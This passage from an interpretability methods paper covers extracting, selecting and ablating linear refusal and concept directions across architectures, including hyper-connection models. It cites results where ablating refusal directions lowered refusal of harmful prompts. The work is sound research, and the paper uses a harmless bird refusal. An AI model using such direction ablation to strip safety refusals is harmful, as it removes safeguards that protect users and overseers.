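The experimenter has to use the same prompts, layer and fitting method to get a direction from each arm. Any of these choices can change the direction, so varying them between arms could create differences that don't come from the architecture.

### Giving every arm the same behaviour

A model trained on ordinary text learns to track whether a review is positive, whether a sentence is in the past tense and which language it is in, because all three affect the next word. These concepts need no extra training. But a small model trained from scratch on web text is unlikely to learn to decline requests, so studying refusal requires giving every model in the experiment the same fine-tuning. The experimenter should still measure the refusal rate before fine-tuning, because Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited in *There Is More to Refusal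 in Large Language Models*, found substantial refusal in models without any chat training.

A harmless refusal is the best choice for small models. Each arm could learn to respond to questions about birds with "Sorry, birds are not a topic I discuss" and answer other questions normally. A model with 150 million parameters should be able to learn this, and removing the refusal would not weaken any safeguard.

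In the closest precedent, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), Son, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on the same two datasets, one for refusing questions the model cannot answer and one for refusing unsafe requests. Models lost much of their general ability when they learned the safety refusals first, but kept it when they learned them second. The arms therefore need the same fine-tuning data in the same order. Different developers had also post-trained the three models, a problem that arms trained from scratch do not have.

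Updating all the weights during fine-tuning is simplest. Methods that need fewer resources, such as LoRA, attach small trainable matrices to selected weight matrices, but attention and a state-space scan have different weight matrices to choose from.

The bird refusal has a confound of its own. If the model refuses every prompt about birds, the difference between refused and answered prompts mixes refusal with birds. The fine-tuning data can reduce this by teaching the model to refuse questions about birds but to carry out other tasks on bird text, such as putting a sentence into the past tense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three coordinates of an activation track birds, questions and refusal. The four kinds of prompt then have these averages:

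| | Questions | Rewriting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| About birds | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| About other things | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Among questions, subtracting other things from birds gives (1, 0, 1), which reflects birds and refusal equally. Among rewriting tasks, the same subtraction gives (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second result from the first leaves (0, 0, 1), which is refusal alone. This works only to the extent that the effects are additive, and it cannot separate refusing from recognising a bird question, because the two always occur together in this data.

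### Checking that the arms behave alike

Before comparing directions, the experimenter has to check that every arm shows the behaviour equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline refuses 96% of bird questions and a state-space model refuses 81%. If ablation brings both down to 10%, refusal drops by 86 points in the baseline and 71 in the state-space model. The second drop is smaller because the state-space model refused less often to begin with, not necessarily because its direction is weaker.

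Two arms can also have equal refusal rates but very different margins between refusing and answering. Even if both refuse every bird question, the arm with the larger margin will need a stronger intervention before it answers. The log-odds of the refusal's first word measure this margin, provided that ordinary answers seldom start with the same word. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, point out that "I" is a poor marker of refusal, because an answer can begin "I can do that!" and a refusal can begin "Here's why I cannot help". For sentiment, the experimenter can add "Overall, the film was" after a review and compare the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word.

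Son and colleagues handled the problem by filtering. They wrote prompts in sets of four, with two that a model should refuse and two closely matched prompts that it should answer. They kept a set only if all six models (the three originals and their fine-tuned versions) behaved as intended on all four prompts, which left 213 of the 269 sets. Filtering makes the refusal rates equal, but it favors easy prompts and could hide that one arm learned refusal poorly. Researchers should therefore report each arm's failure rate before filtering. If the rates differ by more than a margin fixed in advance, such as three points, revising the fine-tuning for all arms is better than using filtering to remove the difference.

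### From prompts to a direction

For layer l and token position i, the difference-in-means direction is

r(l, i) = (1/n₊) Σ x(l, i, p) − (1/n₋) Σ x(l, i, p),

where x(l, i, p) is the activation on prompt p. The first sum runs over the n₊ prompts with the concept and the second over the n₋ prompts without it. Ablation uses r divided by its length. Steering can use r itself, because its length is the distance between the two averages.

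The full protocol has six steps:

1. Write contrasting prompts in pairs that share a template and, as far as possible, a length in tokens.
2. Divide the pairs into training, selection and test sets, so that no template or key word appears in more than one set.
3. Fix the token position.
4. Fix a short list of candidate layers, as fractions of the model's depth.
5. Write down the rule for choosing among the candidates, including how to break ties.
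6. For every seed of every arm, compute the candidates on the training set, choose one on the selection set, freeze it, and only then run the test set.

Matching prompts keeps the direction from picking up style or length. Bosco and Srinivasan generated their prompts by combining a set of templates with harmful and benign actions of equal length. A classifier given only surface features scored 0.54 on these prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a probe on the activations of Falcon-Mamba scored 0.99. When they held out the hardest category of prompts, the probe's score fell to 0.78. A random split of similar prompts can therefore overstate the probe's performance, so the second step separates templates and key words.

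The number of prompts also matters, and published studies vary widely. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses 32 per class, and Siu and colleagues used 180, with another 100 for selection and 512 for testing. If v is the variance of the activations within each class, summed over all coordinates, the expected squared error in r is v(1/n₊ + 1/n₋). In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of this error is perpendicular to r, so the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is roughly

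1/√(1 + v(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)/‖r‖²).

With the invented values v = 400 and ‖r‖ = 5, this comes to 0.71 for 32 prompts per class, 0.89 for 128 and 0.97 for 512. An arm whose activations are more spread out therefore gets a noisier direction from the same prompts, and ablating that direction has less effect. The experimenter can detect this by estimating the direction separately on two halves of the training set and reporting the cosine between the estimates in each arm.

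For refusal, the natural token position is in the chat template after the user's request, just before the reply. The template's tokens are the same for every prompt, so their embeddings cancel in the subtraction. For sentiment or tense, a full stop at the end of the sentence serves the same purpose. Where to read the activation within a layer depends on the token mixer, and if the model has several residual streams, the experimenter also has to choose which streams to read.

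Choosing candidate layers by fraction of depth gives deep and shallow models the same number of candidates. The fractions 0.25, 0.375, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75 correspond to layers 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 in a 24-layer model and layers 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 in a 48-layer model. This range should cover the most useful layers. Son and colleagues found that the directions for their two kinds of refusal agreed most closely at depths between 0.25 and 0.5.

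*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) projects each prompt's activation onto a candidate direction r and selects the layer with the largest gap between the average scores of refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones. Ablating the direction from that layer lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 68% to 20% and left the rate on benign prompts at 0%. However, this selection rule is unsuitable for comparing architectures because it depends on the scale of the activations. On the prompts that define r, the gap is (r/‖r‖)·r = ‖r‖, the length of r. Activations usually grow as layers add to the residual stream, so the rule tends to pick later layers, and a change in normalization could shift its choice without any change in the concept. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the scores removes this dependence on scale.

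A better rule for the bird refusal is to choose the direction whose ablation most reduces the log-odds of refusing, among candidates that induce refusal when added and leave unrelated outputs nearly unchanged when ablated. Ties are also less likely with log-odds than with accuracy. Jiang warns that when probes reach perfect accuracy at several layers, the "best" layer depends on how the software breaks ties, and so does the measured effect of ablation.

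*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) is a good model for the last step. It describes choosing a layer on two development sets, confirming it on a third, and freezing the direction before the main analysis, with no development scene among the test cases. It sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, which is sensible for one model but would give each arm different prompts. With several arms, it is better to sort prompts by the intended behaviour and compute directions from the prompts that every arm handles correctly.

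### A fixed site or a fixed search

An experimenter can treat the arms equally by fixing either the site or the search. With a fixed site, the experimenter uses the same depth and token position in every arm, for example the middle layer and the last token of the template. With a fixed search, the experimenter chooses each arm's site from the same candidates by the same rule, so the sites may differ between arms.

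Published searches have selected different layers and token positions for different models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used layer 20 and the second-to-last token for Gemma 2 9B, but layer 14 and the last token for Qwen 7B. For Llama 3 8B, it used layer 16 for steering and layer 12 for ablation, at different tokens. A single fixed site would have missed at least some of these, so a weak effect there might only mean that the direction is strongest elsewhere.

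Searching more candidates tends to produce a larger best measured effect, even when the arms are identical. Suppose every candidate in both arms truly lowers refusal by 20 points, and each measurement has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of five candidates will measure 24.7 points on average, and the best of fifty will measure 29.0. If the experimenter tried five sites in the baseline and fifty in the new architecture, the new architecture's direction would seem over four points stronger.

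In this example a fresh test set solves the problem, because both directions fall back to 20 points. It does not help if the candidates really differ. If their true effects vary around 20 points with a standard deviation of 4, and the measurements are exact, the averages are again 24.7 and 29.0, but the gap remains on the test set. The extra four points are real but come from the additional search, so the only remedy is to search equally in every arm. Neighbouring layers give similar directions, which makes the gap smaller than in this example. It can still arise unintentionally, for instance when the rule is to try every layer and one arm has twice as many layers, or when someone spends an extra week getting the new architecture to work.

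Both versions are worth reporting. If two arms differ at the fixed site but agree after an equal search, the architecture has probably moved the direction without weakening it. If they still differ, the direction is more likely to be weaker or to lie outside the candidate sites.

### Selecting a direction without reading the outputs

A rule based on behaviour requires a way to recognise the behaviour in the text, which is harder when models phrase it differently. Siu and colleagues designed COSMIC to choose a direction from activations alone. It works as follows:

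1. Find the 10% of layers where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity. These are the scoring layers.
2. For each candidate direction, run the harmless prompts with the direction added and the harmful prompts with it ablated.
3. Average the activations at the scoring layers in each condition, and join the averages from the different layers into one long vector.
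4. Add two cosines. One compares the harmless prompts under steering with the unedited harmful prompts, and the other compares the harmful prompts under ablation with the unedited harmless prompts.
5. Choose the candidate with the highest total, after excluding late layers and any direction that disturbs the output on harmless prompts too much.

Siu and colleagues tested eight chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and report that steering worked about as well as with earlier selection methods. The same steps would work for contrasting bird questions with other questions, or positive reviews with negative ones.

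A high COSMIC score does not guarantee that the direction represents refusal. Because r is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, adding it to the harmless prompts makes their average equal to the harmful one at the edited layer and token position. This happens even if r represents only the topic or length of the prompts. The score is informative only at later layers, where it depends on how the model processes the edit. Matched prompts are therefore as important for COSMIC as for any other rule.

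COSMIC scores are also not comparable between arms. Gemma-2-27B has unusually high cosine similarity between harmful and harmless prompts even without an intervention, so most candidates would probably score well there. An experimenter should use COSMIC only to rank candidates within one arm. In a 24-layer model, 10% of the layers is only two, so it helps to check that using four layers selects the same candidate. COSMIC probably works best here as a second selection rule. If it and the behavioural rule lead to the same conclusion about the arms, that conclusion does not depend on how the experimenter detected refusals.

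### Means, probes and nullspace projection

Difference-in-means and linear probes are two of several ways to get a direction from the same activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe can separate the classes better than difference-in-means because it uses all the training activations, not only the two class averages.

A difference in means and a probe can give quite different directions. For refusal in a small model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.46 between them, against about 0.02 for random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The difference in means, r, lay almost entirely in a plane where the activations vary most. The probe's direction was closer to Σ⁻¹r, where Σ is the covariance of the activations, which gives less weight to high-variance coordinates.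 For example, with r = (3, 1) and variances of 9 and 1, Σ⁻¹r is (1/3, 1), and its cosine with r is 0.6. A change of architecture that affected only the variances would therefore rotate the probe's direction but not r.

A direction that classifies better does not necessarily control behavior better. Bosco and Srinivasan found that their probe's direction detected harmful prompts well, but amplifying it did not control refusal, whereas amplifying the difference in means did. According to Jiang, a probe can go wrong when researchers rescale each coordinate to equal variance before fitting it, as they often do, because converting the result back gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary. In a pretrained Mamba fine-tuned to track parity, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so ablating it removed almost nothing. Jiang disregards single-direction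 results when the activations have less than three times as much energy along the direction as along random ones. An experimenter can apply the same check to every direction in every arm.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It tested about a dozen methods on 500 concepts at each of four sites in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. For steering, a language model graded each output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of these grades. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means beat sparse autoencoders on both detection and steering. Only one method that edits activations, designed by Wu and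 colleagues, could compete with prompting and fine-tuning at steering.

An architecture comparison needs a measurement that works the same way in every model. Difference-in-means should be the main method, even if it is not the best way to control a model, because it has no learning rate, penalty or stopping point to tune. This prevents either architecture from gaining an advantage through extra tuning of the extraction method. A probe should then be used to check whether the conclusion depends on using difference-in-means.

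Iterative nullspace projection instead measures how much of the space an experimenter has to remove before the concept is no longer linearly readable. The procedure, which *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) describes for a different kind of data, trains a linear classifier, ablates its direction, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class. Because it refits the classifier each time, it detects additional copies of a concept that survive a single ablation. In Jiang's two pretrained models, removing the whole subspace reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by under 3%.

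The number of directions removed can differ between arms, and removing many directions damages a model whatever they contain. On Jiang's nested-bracket task, in models 128 dimensions wide, removing even random subspaces began to hurt performance once they had more than 32 dimensions. Comparing the arms therefore requires removing the same number of directions from each, with random subspaces of that size removed in each arm as a control.

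### One refusal direction or several

The direction also depends on which kinds of refusal the prompts contain. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, are incomplete, or assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling noise lowers such cosines, especially with 32 prompts per class, so they should be compared with the cosines between repeated estimates for the same kind of refusal. The study drew independent sets of prompts for this comparison where it had enough data.

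Steering along any of the 11 refusal directions had nearly the same effect. As the strength rose, the models refused more prompts, both harmful and benign, until they refused almost everything. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a complaint that information was missing. The choice of direction mattered much more for ablation. In Gemma, ablating a direction from one kind of refusal stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals of harmful prompts, while ablating a direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81.1%. The mix of prompts used to extract a direction can therefore change the result several-fold even when the architecture stays the same, so it has to be identical in every arm.

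Son and colleagues found more overlap between refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two directions agreed most. They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a shared direction halfway between them. This adds no new evidence, because two unit vectors with cosine c always have a projection of √((1 + c)/2) onto the direction halfway between them, which is 0.71 even when they are perpendicular. Their probe results are better evidence for a difference. A probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, while a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy.

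Directions with low cosine similarity can still control the same behaviour, so a separate test is needed to measure how many directions that control requires. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the number of directions beyond which adding more should bring little further improvement in steering and ablation. The study tested 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction was enough for refusals that came from safety training, and different methods found different directions that worked about equally well. When the models were instructed to refuse harmless requests, even five directions were not enough.

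It is unclear which of these cases a trained refusal of bird questions would resemble. The study also used different methods in the two cases, comparing harmful with harmless prompts to find the safety directions, and finished refusals with finished answers to find the others. An activation at the end of a refusal may represent what the model has just written more than its decision to refuse, which could explain some of the failure. The experimenter can avoid this problem with the bird refusal by comparing prompts, but should still test several ranks in every arm.

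The test can start from the main direction r. The experimenter takes the activation difference for each matched training pair, removes its component along r, and finds the directions that capture most of what remains, using a singular value decomposition. Adding these to r one at a time gives nested subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one of these subspaces, ablation becomes

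x' = x − VVᵀx,

which for a single direction is the ordinary formula. Every arm should have the same ranks, the same range of depths for the ablation, and random subspaces of each rank as controls. It is also necessary to check that the answers stay coherent, because in Qwen2.5-3B ablating three or five directions began to damage the text and the scores fell.

Suppose this gives the following reductions in the rate of refusing bird questions, in percentage points (the numbers are invented):

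| Directions removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 83 | 84 | 84 |
| State-space model | 55 | 71 | 82 | 83 |

The full table suggests that both models represent refusal in a linear subspace, and that this subspace has about three dimensions in the state-space model. Someone who tested only one direction would conclude that refusal is less linear in that model.

Steering is less suitable than ablation for testing the effect of rank. With five possible strengths for each direction, there are 5 settings to try at rank one and 3,125 at rank five, so the higher rank would benefit from a much wider search. Setting the strengths from the difference in means avoids the search, but because every subspace contains r, it adds the same vector at every rank and can't show whether rank matters. The experimenter can instead steer with r alone in every arm and use only ablation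 to test rank.

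## Changing the residual topology

The extraction protocol reads one activation vector for each layer and token. A model with hyper-connections stores several in parallel, usually four, and a direction could lie in one of them or span them all. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports finding no earlier work on whether direction-based interventions remain valid in such models. The question now matters in practice because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) introduces two models that use mHC, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a successor that keeps the parallel streams.

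### The update and its three maps

Stack the n streams as the rows of a matrix X, so that X has n rows and C columns, where C is the width of one stream. The hyper-connection update from the first section is then

X' = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X),

where F is an attention layer or an MLP. Each F has its own row of n read weights (H_pre), row of n write weights (H_post) and n × n mixing matrix (H_res).

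For example, suppose two streams have values of 4 and 2 in one coordinate (all the numbers are invented). With read weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the layer's input in that coordinate is 2.5. If the layer's output there is 1, the write weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and each stream keeps 75% of its own value and adds 25% of the other's, then the new values are 3.5 + 1.5 = 5 and 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, compute all three maps from the current state, so the maps differ from token to token. They join the streams into one long vector, normalize it, multiply it by learned matrices and add learned constants. They then apply a sigmoid to keep each read weight between 0 and 1, and twice a sigmoid to keep each write weight between 0 and 2. For H_res, they make every entry positive, then alternately rescale the columns and rows for 20 rounds so that the sum of each approaches one.

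With one stream (n = 1), the only doubly stochastic matrix is the number 1, and the update becomes x' = x + wF(ax), where a is the read weight and w is the write weight. Setting both to 1 gives the ordinary residual stream, but a model trained with the mHC formulas at n = 1 would still learn a and w. The read weight would hardly matter, because most layers normalize their input, which cancels it, but w would scale each layer's output differently for each token. The baseline should therefore be an ordinary transformer rather than mHC with n = 1.

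An ordinary transformer can also be written with four streams. Models with hyper-connections usually start from n identical copies of the embedding. If every read weight is 1/n and every write weight is 1, each layer reads the average of the copies and adds the same output to all of them. Doubly stochastic mixing has no effect on identical rows, so the copies stay identical. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained this version and several others as mixture-of-experts models, each with 15 billion parameters in total, only some of which are used for each token.

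| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | None | 1.678 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 |
| Learned | None (H_res = I) | 1.660 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 |

The first two rows agree, as the algebra predicts, so the fixed-weight version is a good choice for an arm that should show no effect. If its directions differ from the baseline's by more than seed variation, the most likely cause is a mistake in the code that handles several streams.

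The other rows separate the effects of the maps. Learned read and write weights reach a loss of 1.660 without any mixing, and adding doubly stochastic mixing barely improves it. An experimenter who can run only one multi-stream arm could therefore leave mixing out. Zhang and colleagues report that Tencent's Hy4 preview does this. Leaving it out would also simplify the analysis, because each stream would keep its identity from the first layer to the last. Conclusions about DeepSeek's models would still need an arm with full mHC. All four versions in the lower rows have a loss about 0.02 below the baseline's, so experimenters should compare directions at equal loss as well as at equal tokens.

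### What the doubly stochastic constraint does

The rows of H_res sum to one, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones before the layer adds its output. The columns also sum to one, so mixing keeps the total over all streams constant. Together, these conditions prevent mixing from increasing the norm of X. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so this limit holds for mixing over any number of layers.

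Without the constraint, small gains at each layer multiply. In models with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues measured the largest absolute row or column sum in the product of the mixing matrices. It peaked at about 3,000 with the original hyper-connections and at about 1.6 with mHC. It would be 1 if the constraint held exactly, but 20 rounds of rescaling do not quite enforce the constraint. Each round ends by rescaling the rows, so the row sums are correct up to rounding error and the column sums are only approximate.

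### Four meanings of "the direction"

With n streams, ablating "the direction" can mean any of four operations:

| The direction is | Ablation removes | Dimensions removed from X | Depends on stream labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector r for all streams | r from every stream | n | No |
| A vector r_i for each stream | r_i from stream i | n | Yes |
| One vector R in the flattened space of size nC | R from the joined streams | 1 | Yes |
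| One vector r at the layer's input | r from H_pre X | None | No |

All four meanings are equivalent when there is one stream, but they can give different results on the same four-stream model, so the experimenter has to choose one before looking at any effects.

Applying difference-in-means to X gives a matrix D with n rows. The rows are the per-stream directions, and D as a whole is the flattened direction. A shared vector describes the concept well if the rows are nearly parallel. A singular value decomposition of D can measure this by giving the share of D's squared length that the best single vector accounts for. With rows (4, 0) and (0, 3), for example, the best single vector is (1, 0), which accounts for 16/25, or 64%. Removing it from both streams leaves the second row unchanged.

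Hyper-connections cannot rotate a direction on its way from one layer to another. The three maps only combine streams, so a layer's output o arrives at any later layer's input as some number times o. For models without mixing, Zhang and colleagues give this number as the dot product of the earlier layer's write weights and the later layer's read weights. Mixing changes only this number.

Linear directions may exist because a layer can write along a fixed vector and any later layer can read it. Hyper-connections preserve that arrangement, which weakens one reason for expecting topology to matter. But they allow the same vector to represent different concepts in different streams. One layer could write refusal along r into stream 1, another could write past tense along r into stream 2, and later layers could read either stream. In a single stream, the two concepts would be indistinguishable.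 If models with hyper-connections do this, removing r from every stream would damage both concepts, whereas removing it from stream 1 would affect only refusal.

For the main comparison, the layer's input is the best place to extract the direction, because it has the same width as the baseline's residual stream and does not depend on how the streams are numbered. The experimenter can then ablate this direction from every stream, and can extract a separate direction from each stream to find out whether the streams differ.

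### Ablation and mixing

Write r as a column of C numbers with length 1, and let P = I − rrᵀ. Removing r from every stream turns X into XP. Then

H_res(XP) = (H_res X)P,

because matrix multiplication is associative. Mixing combines the rows of X while ablation acts within each row, so the order makes no difference, whatever the mixing matrix is. Once r is gone from every stream, mixing cannot bring it back. Only the output of a later layer can.

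A flattened direction R has the same shape as X. Let ⟨R, X⟩ be the sum of the products of matching entries, and scale R so that ⟨R, R⟩ = 1. Ablating first and then mixing gives

H_res X − (H_res R)⟨R, X⟩,

while mixing first and then ablating gives

H_res X − R⟨R, H_res X⟩.

The two agree for every X only if H_res R = cR and H_resᵀR = cR for the same number c, and most choices of R do not satisfy this.

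The earlier example shows the difference. Suppose the two streams have components 4 and 2 along r, with the same 75/25 mixing, and R consists of r in stream 1 and zeros in stream 2. Ablating before mixing leaves 0.5 and 1.5, because mixing carries some of the concept from stream 2 back into stream 1. Ablating after mixing leaves 0 and 2.5. The same problem occurs when R has a different direction in each stream. In both cases, the experimenter has to repeat the ablation after every mixing step and state where it happens.

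Ablation does commute with doubly stochastic mixing for one flattened direction, the one with equal copies of r in all streams. But ablating this direction removes less than ablating r from each stream. In the example, it subtracts the average component, 3, from both streams and leaves 1 and −1, so a layer that reads mostly from stream 1 would still receive part of the concept.

Two of the four meanings can produce the same model output. If the maps are held fixed, ablating r from every stream after every layer is equivalent to ablating it from every layer's input, as long as the second ablation also covers the final step that combines the streams. The second ablation leaves r in the streams, but no layer receives it.

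Removing r from every stream takes away n of the state's nC dimensions, the same fraction (1/C) as removing one direction from an ordinary residual stream. The random control should likewise remove one random vector from every stream. Removing a random direction from the flattened space would be too weak a control, because it takes away only one of the nC dimensions.

### Steering and the read weights

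Adding v to every stream turns X into X + 1vᵀ, where 1 is a column of n ones. Since the rows of H_res sum to one, H_res 1 = 1, and so

H_res(X + 1vᵀ) = H_res X + 1vᵀ.

The added vector v passes through any number of mixing steps unchanged. This requires only that the rows of each mixing matrix sum to 1, a condition mHC enforces more exactly than the one on column sums. With unconstrained mixing, each stream would carry v multiplied by a row sum, and these factors would compound from layer to layer.

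The next layer does not receive v itself, however. Its input becomes

H_pre(X + 1vᵀ) = H_pre X + sv,

where s is the sum of the read weights. With weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, s is 1.6. At another layer or another token it might be 0.6. An experimenter who adds a vector of length 2 to every stream would then deliver a length of 3.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

Normalization removes some of this variation. If all the streams were identical, the whole input would grow by the factor s, and the layer's normalization would cancel the growth. In trained models the streams differ. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.404 between the streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the 284-billion-parameter model, after the first layer. If a layer gives equal weight to two streams of equal length with this cosine, they partly cancel,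 and their average is only 84% as long as either one. The average of two copies of v is still v, so steering would be about 19% stronger, relative to the rest of the input, than in a model with one stream of that length.

Dividing the layer's input by s corrects for both effects. The result is a weighted average of the streams, and adding v to every stream shifts this average by exactly v. The average is the natural counterpart of the baseline's residual stream, both for extracting directions and for expressing a steering vector's length as a fraction of the activation's length.

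### Freezing the maps or recomputing them

Because mHC computes its maps from the state, editing the state also changes the maps. A steering vector can therefore shift the read weights of later layers, changing which streams those layers use.

The experimenter can freeze the maps by running the unedited prompt, saving every H_pre, H_post and H_res, and using the saved values in the edited run. The intervention then acts only through the layers' own computations. Letting the edited run compute new maps instead gives the full effect. The difference between the two results measures how much of the intervention's effect comes from rerouting.

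Two of the conclusions above hold either way. A vector removed from every stream stays out of the mixed streams whatever the new H_res is, and a vector added to every stream passes unchanged through any matrix whose rows sum to one. But the sum s can change when the maps do, and ablating the layer's input is no longer equivalent to ablating the streams, because when only the input is ablated, the maps still depend on streams that contain r.

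Recomputing the maps should be the default in an architecture comparison. Attention patterns in the baseline also respond to an edit, and ordinary ablation experiments don't freeze them, so freezing the maps would constrain only one of the two models. Freezing is also impractical when the model generates its own text, because the edited run soon contains tokens that have no saved maps. Freezing works best as a second measurement on fixed text.

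The choice may matter little for the mixing matrices. Zhao and colleagues replaced each mixing matrix in the first half of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its average over many tokens, and perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose by only 0.2%. This suggests that token-by-token changes in H_res contribute little to ordinary text prediction. However, they did not average the read and write weights, and the result may not carry over to steered activations, which may be unlike any that occur in ordinary text.

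### Matching streams between seeds

Stream numbering is arbitrary. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) express this as a symmetry in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*. The symmetry replaces X by ΠX, H_res by ΠH_resΠᵀ, H_pre by H_preΠᵀ and H_post by H_postΠᵀ, where Π is a permutation matrix that reorders the streams. The layer's input is unchanged, because H_preΠᵀΠX = H_pre X, and the new state is ΠX'. The model therefore computes the same function with its streams in a different order.

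The streams start as copies, so small random differences in initialization and data determine which role each one takes. Stream 2 in one seed may correspond to stream 0 in another. Averaging the stream 2 direction over five seeds would then combine unrelated vectors and make the per-stream directions look unstable.

Four streams have only 24 possible orderings, so the experimenter can try them all and keep the one that makes two seeds most alike. To judge this, the experimenter could compare each stream's share of the read and write weights at every layer, measured on neutral text. Choosing the ordering that makes the refusal directions agree best would be circular. Even random vectors would seem to agree somewhat under the best of 24 orderings, so any control comparison needs its own search for the best ordering.

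Using a single ordering for the whole model means assuming that stream 2 at layer 5 is still stream 2 at layer 20. This is reasonable when H_res stays close to the identity. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that the largest entry in a typical row of H_res is close to 1 throughout a 0.75-billion-parameter model with mHC. But a large entry can be off the diagonal, so this doesn't show that H_res is close to the identity. *cmHC* (2026) describes cases in which the matrices mostly permute the streams instead of mixing them. In those cases, the experimenter has to follow each stream through the layers by its largest entry before comparing seeds.

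A model's streams can also have fixed roles from the start. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* assigns a different training objective to each stream, which removes the matching problem. But these objectives also change what the model learns to do, so the model would differ from the baseline in more than its topology.

### How trained models use their streams

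An experiment on topology is informative only if the multi-stream model uses several streams. Three studies from 2026 examined whether such models do, and they disagreed.

Alimaskina and colleagues trained four-stream models with 120 million and 360 million parameters using mHC-lite, a variant that builds H_res directly as a weighted average of permutations. In the smaller model, after about 1.3 billion tokens, a single stream supplied most of each layer's input and received most of its output. That stream's norm also grew much larger than the others' in the deeper layers. They call this pattern stream collapse.

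They also trained crosscoders at every second layer. A crosscoder learns one set of sparse features shared by all the streams, with a separate decoder vector for each feature in each stream. They assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features went to the stream that already dominated reading and writing. This evidence is weakened by the fact that a stream with longer activation vectors takes longer decoder vectors to reconstruct. Unless the streams are first rescaled to equal length, the result partly repeats the finding about their lengths.

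In a further test, they retrained the models with H_res fixed to the identity except at every sixth layer. Perplexity on held-out text from the training corpus fell from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and rose from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one. The models had evidently gained little from most of the mixing. Results were less consistent on another corpus, C4, where perplexity rose from 50.95 to 55.15 in the larger mHC-lite model but fell from 55.39 to 51.38 in the corresponding model with standard mHC.

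*Ablate and Rescue*, which the first section drew on for the update formula, found a more even division of labour. Its model has 781 million parameters, 36 layers and four streams. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Run the model on a text and save its maps and activations.
2. With the maps frozen, set two streams to zero at one layer and measure the KL divergence, which shows how far the next-token probabilities have moved.
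3. Restore one of the two streams from the saved activations and measure the KL divergence again.
4. Report the percentage by which restoring the stream reduced the divergence.

Restoring any one of the four streams undid more than half the damage on average, so no single stream was responsible for nearly all of the effect. Averaged over its three partners, stream 0 undid 79% of the damage, stream 2 undid 76%, stream 3 undid 73% and stream 1 undid 61%. The streams were still not interchangeable. When the experiment removed streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 67%, even though their activations were similar by a standard measure. Streams with similar activations may therefore contribute differently to a behaviour, which is a reason to test per-stream directions by ablation as well as by cosine similarity.

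The model in *Ablate and Rescue* was trained on only about 3.2 billion tokens, or four per parameter, and just 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed the study's knowledge check. It is unclear how its streams would divide computation after longer training.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is at the other extreme, with over 32 trillion training tokens. Zhao and colleagues measured the read and write weights at 86 sites, one for the attention layer and one for the feed-forward layer in each of 43 blocks. If p_i is stream i's share of the weights at a site, their effective number of streams is

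1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²).

This measure is 4 when the four streams have equal shares and 1 when one stream has the entire share. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. The average was 1.998 for reading and 1.775 for writing, so about two of the four streams accounted for most of the reading and writing at a typical site.

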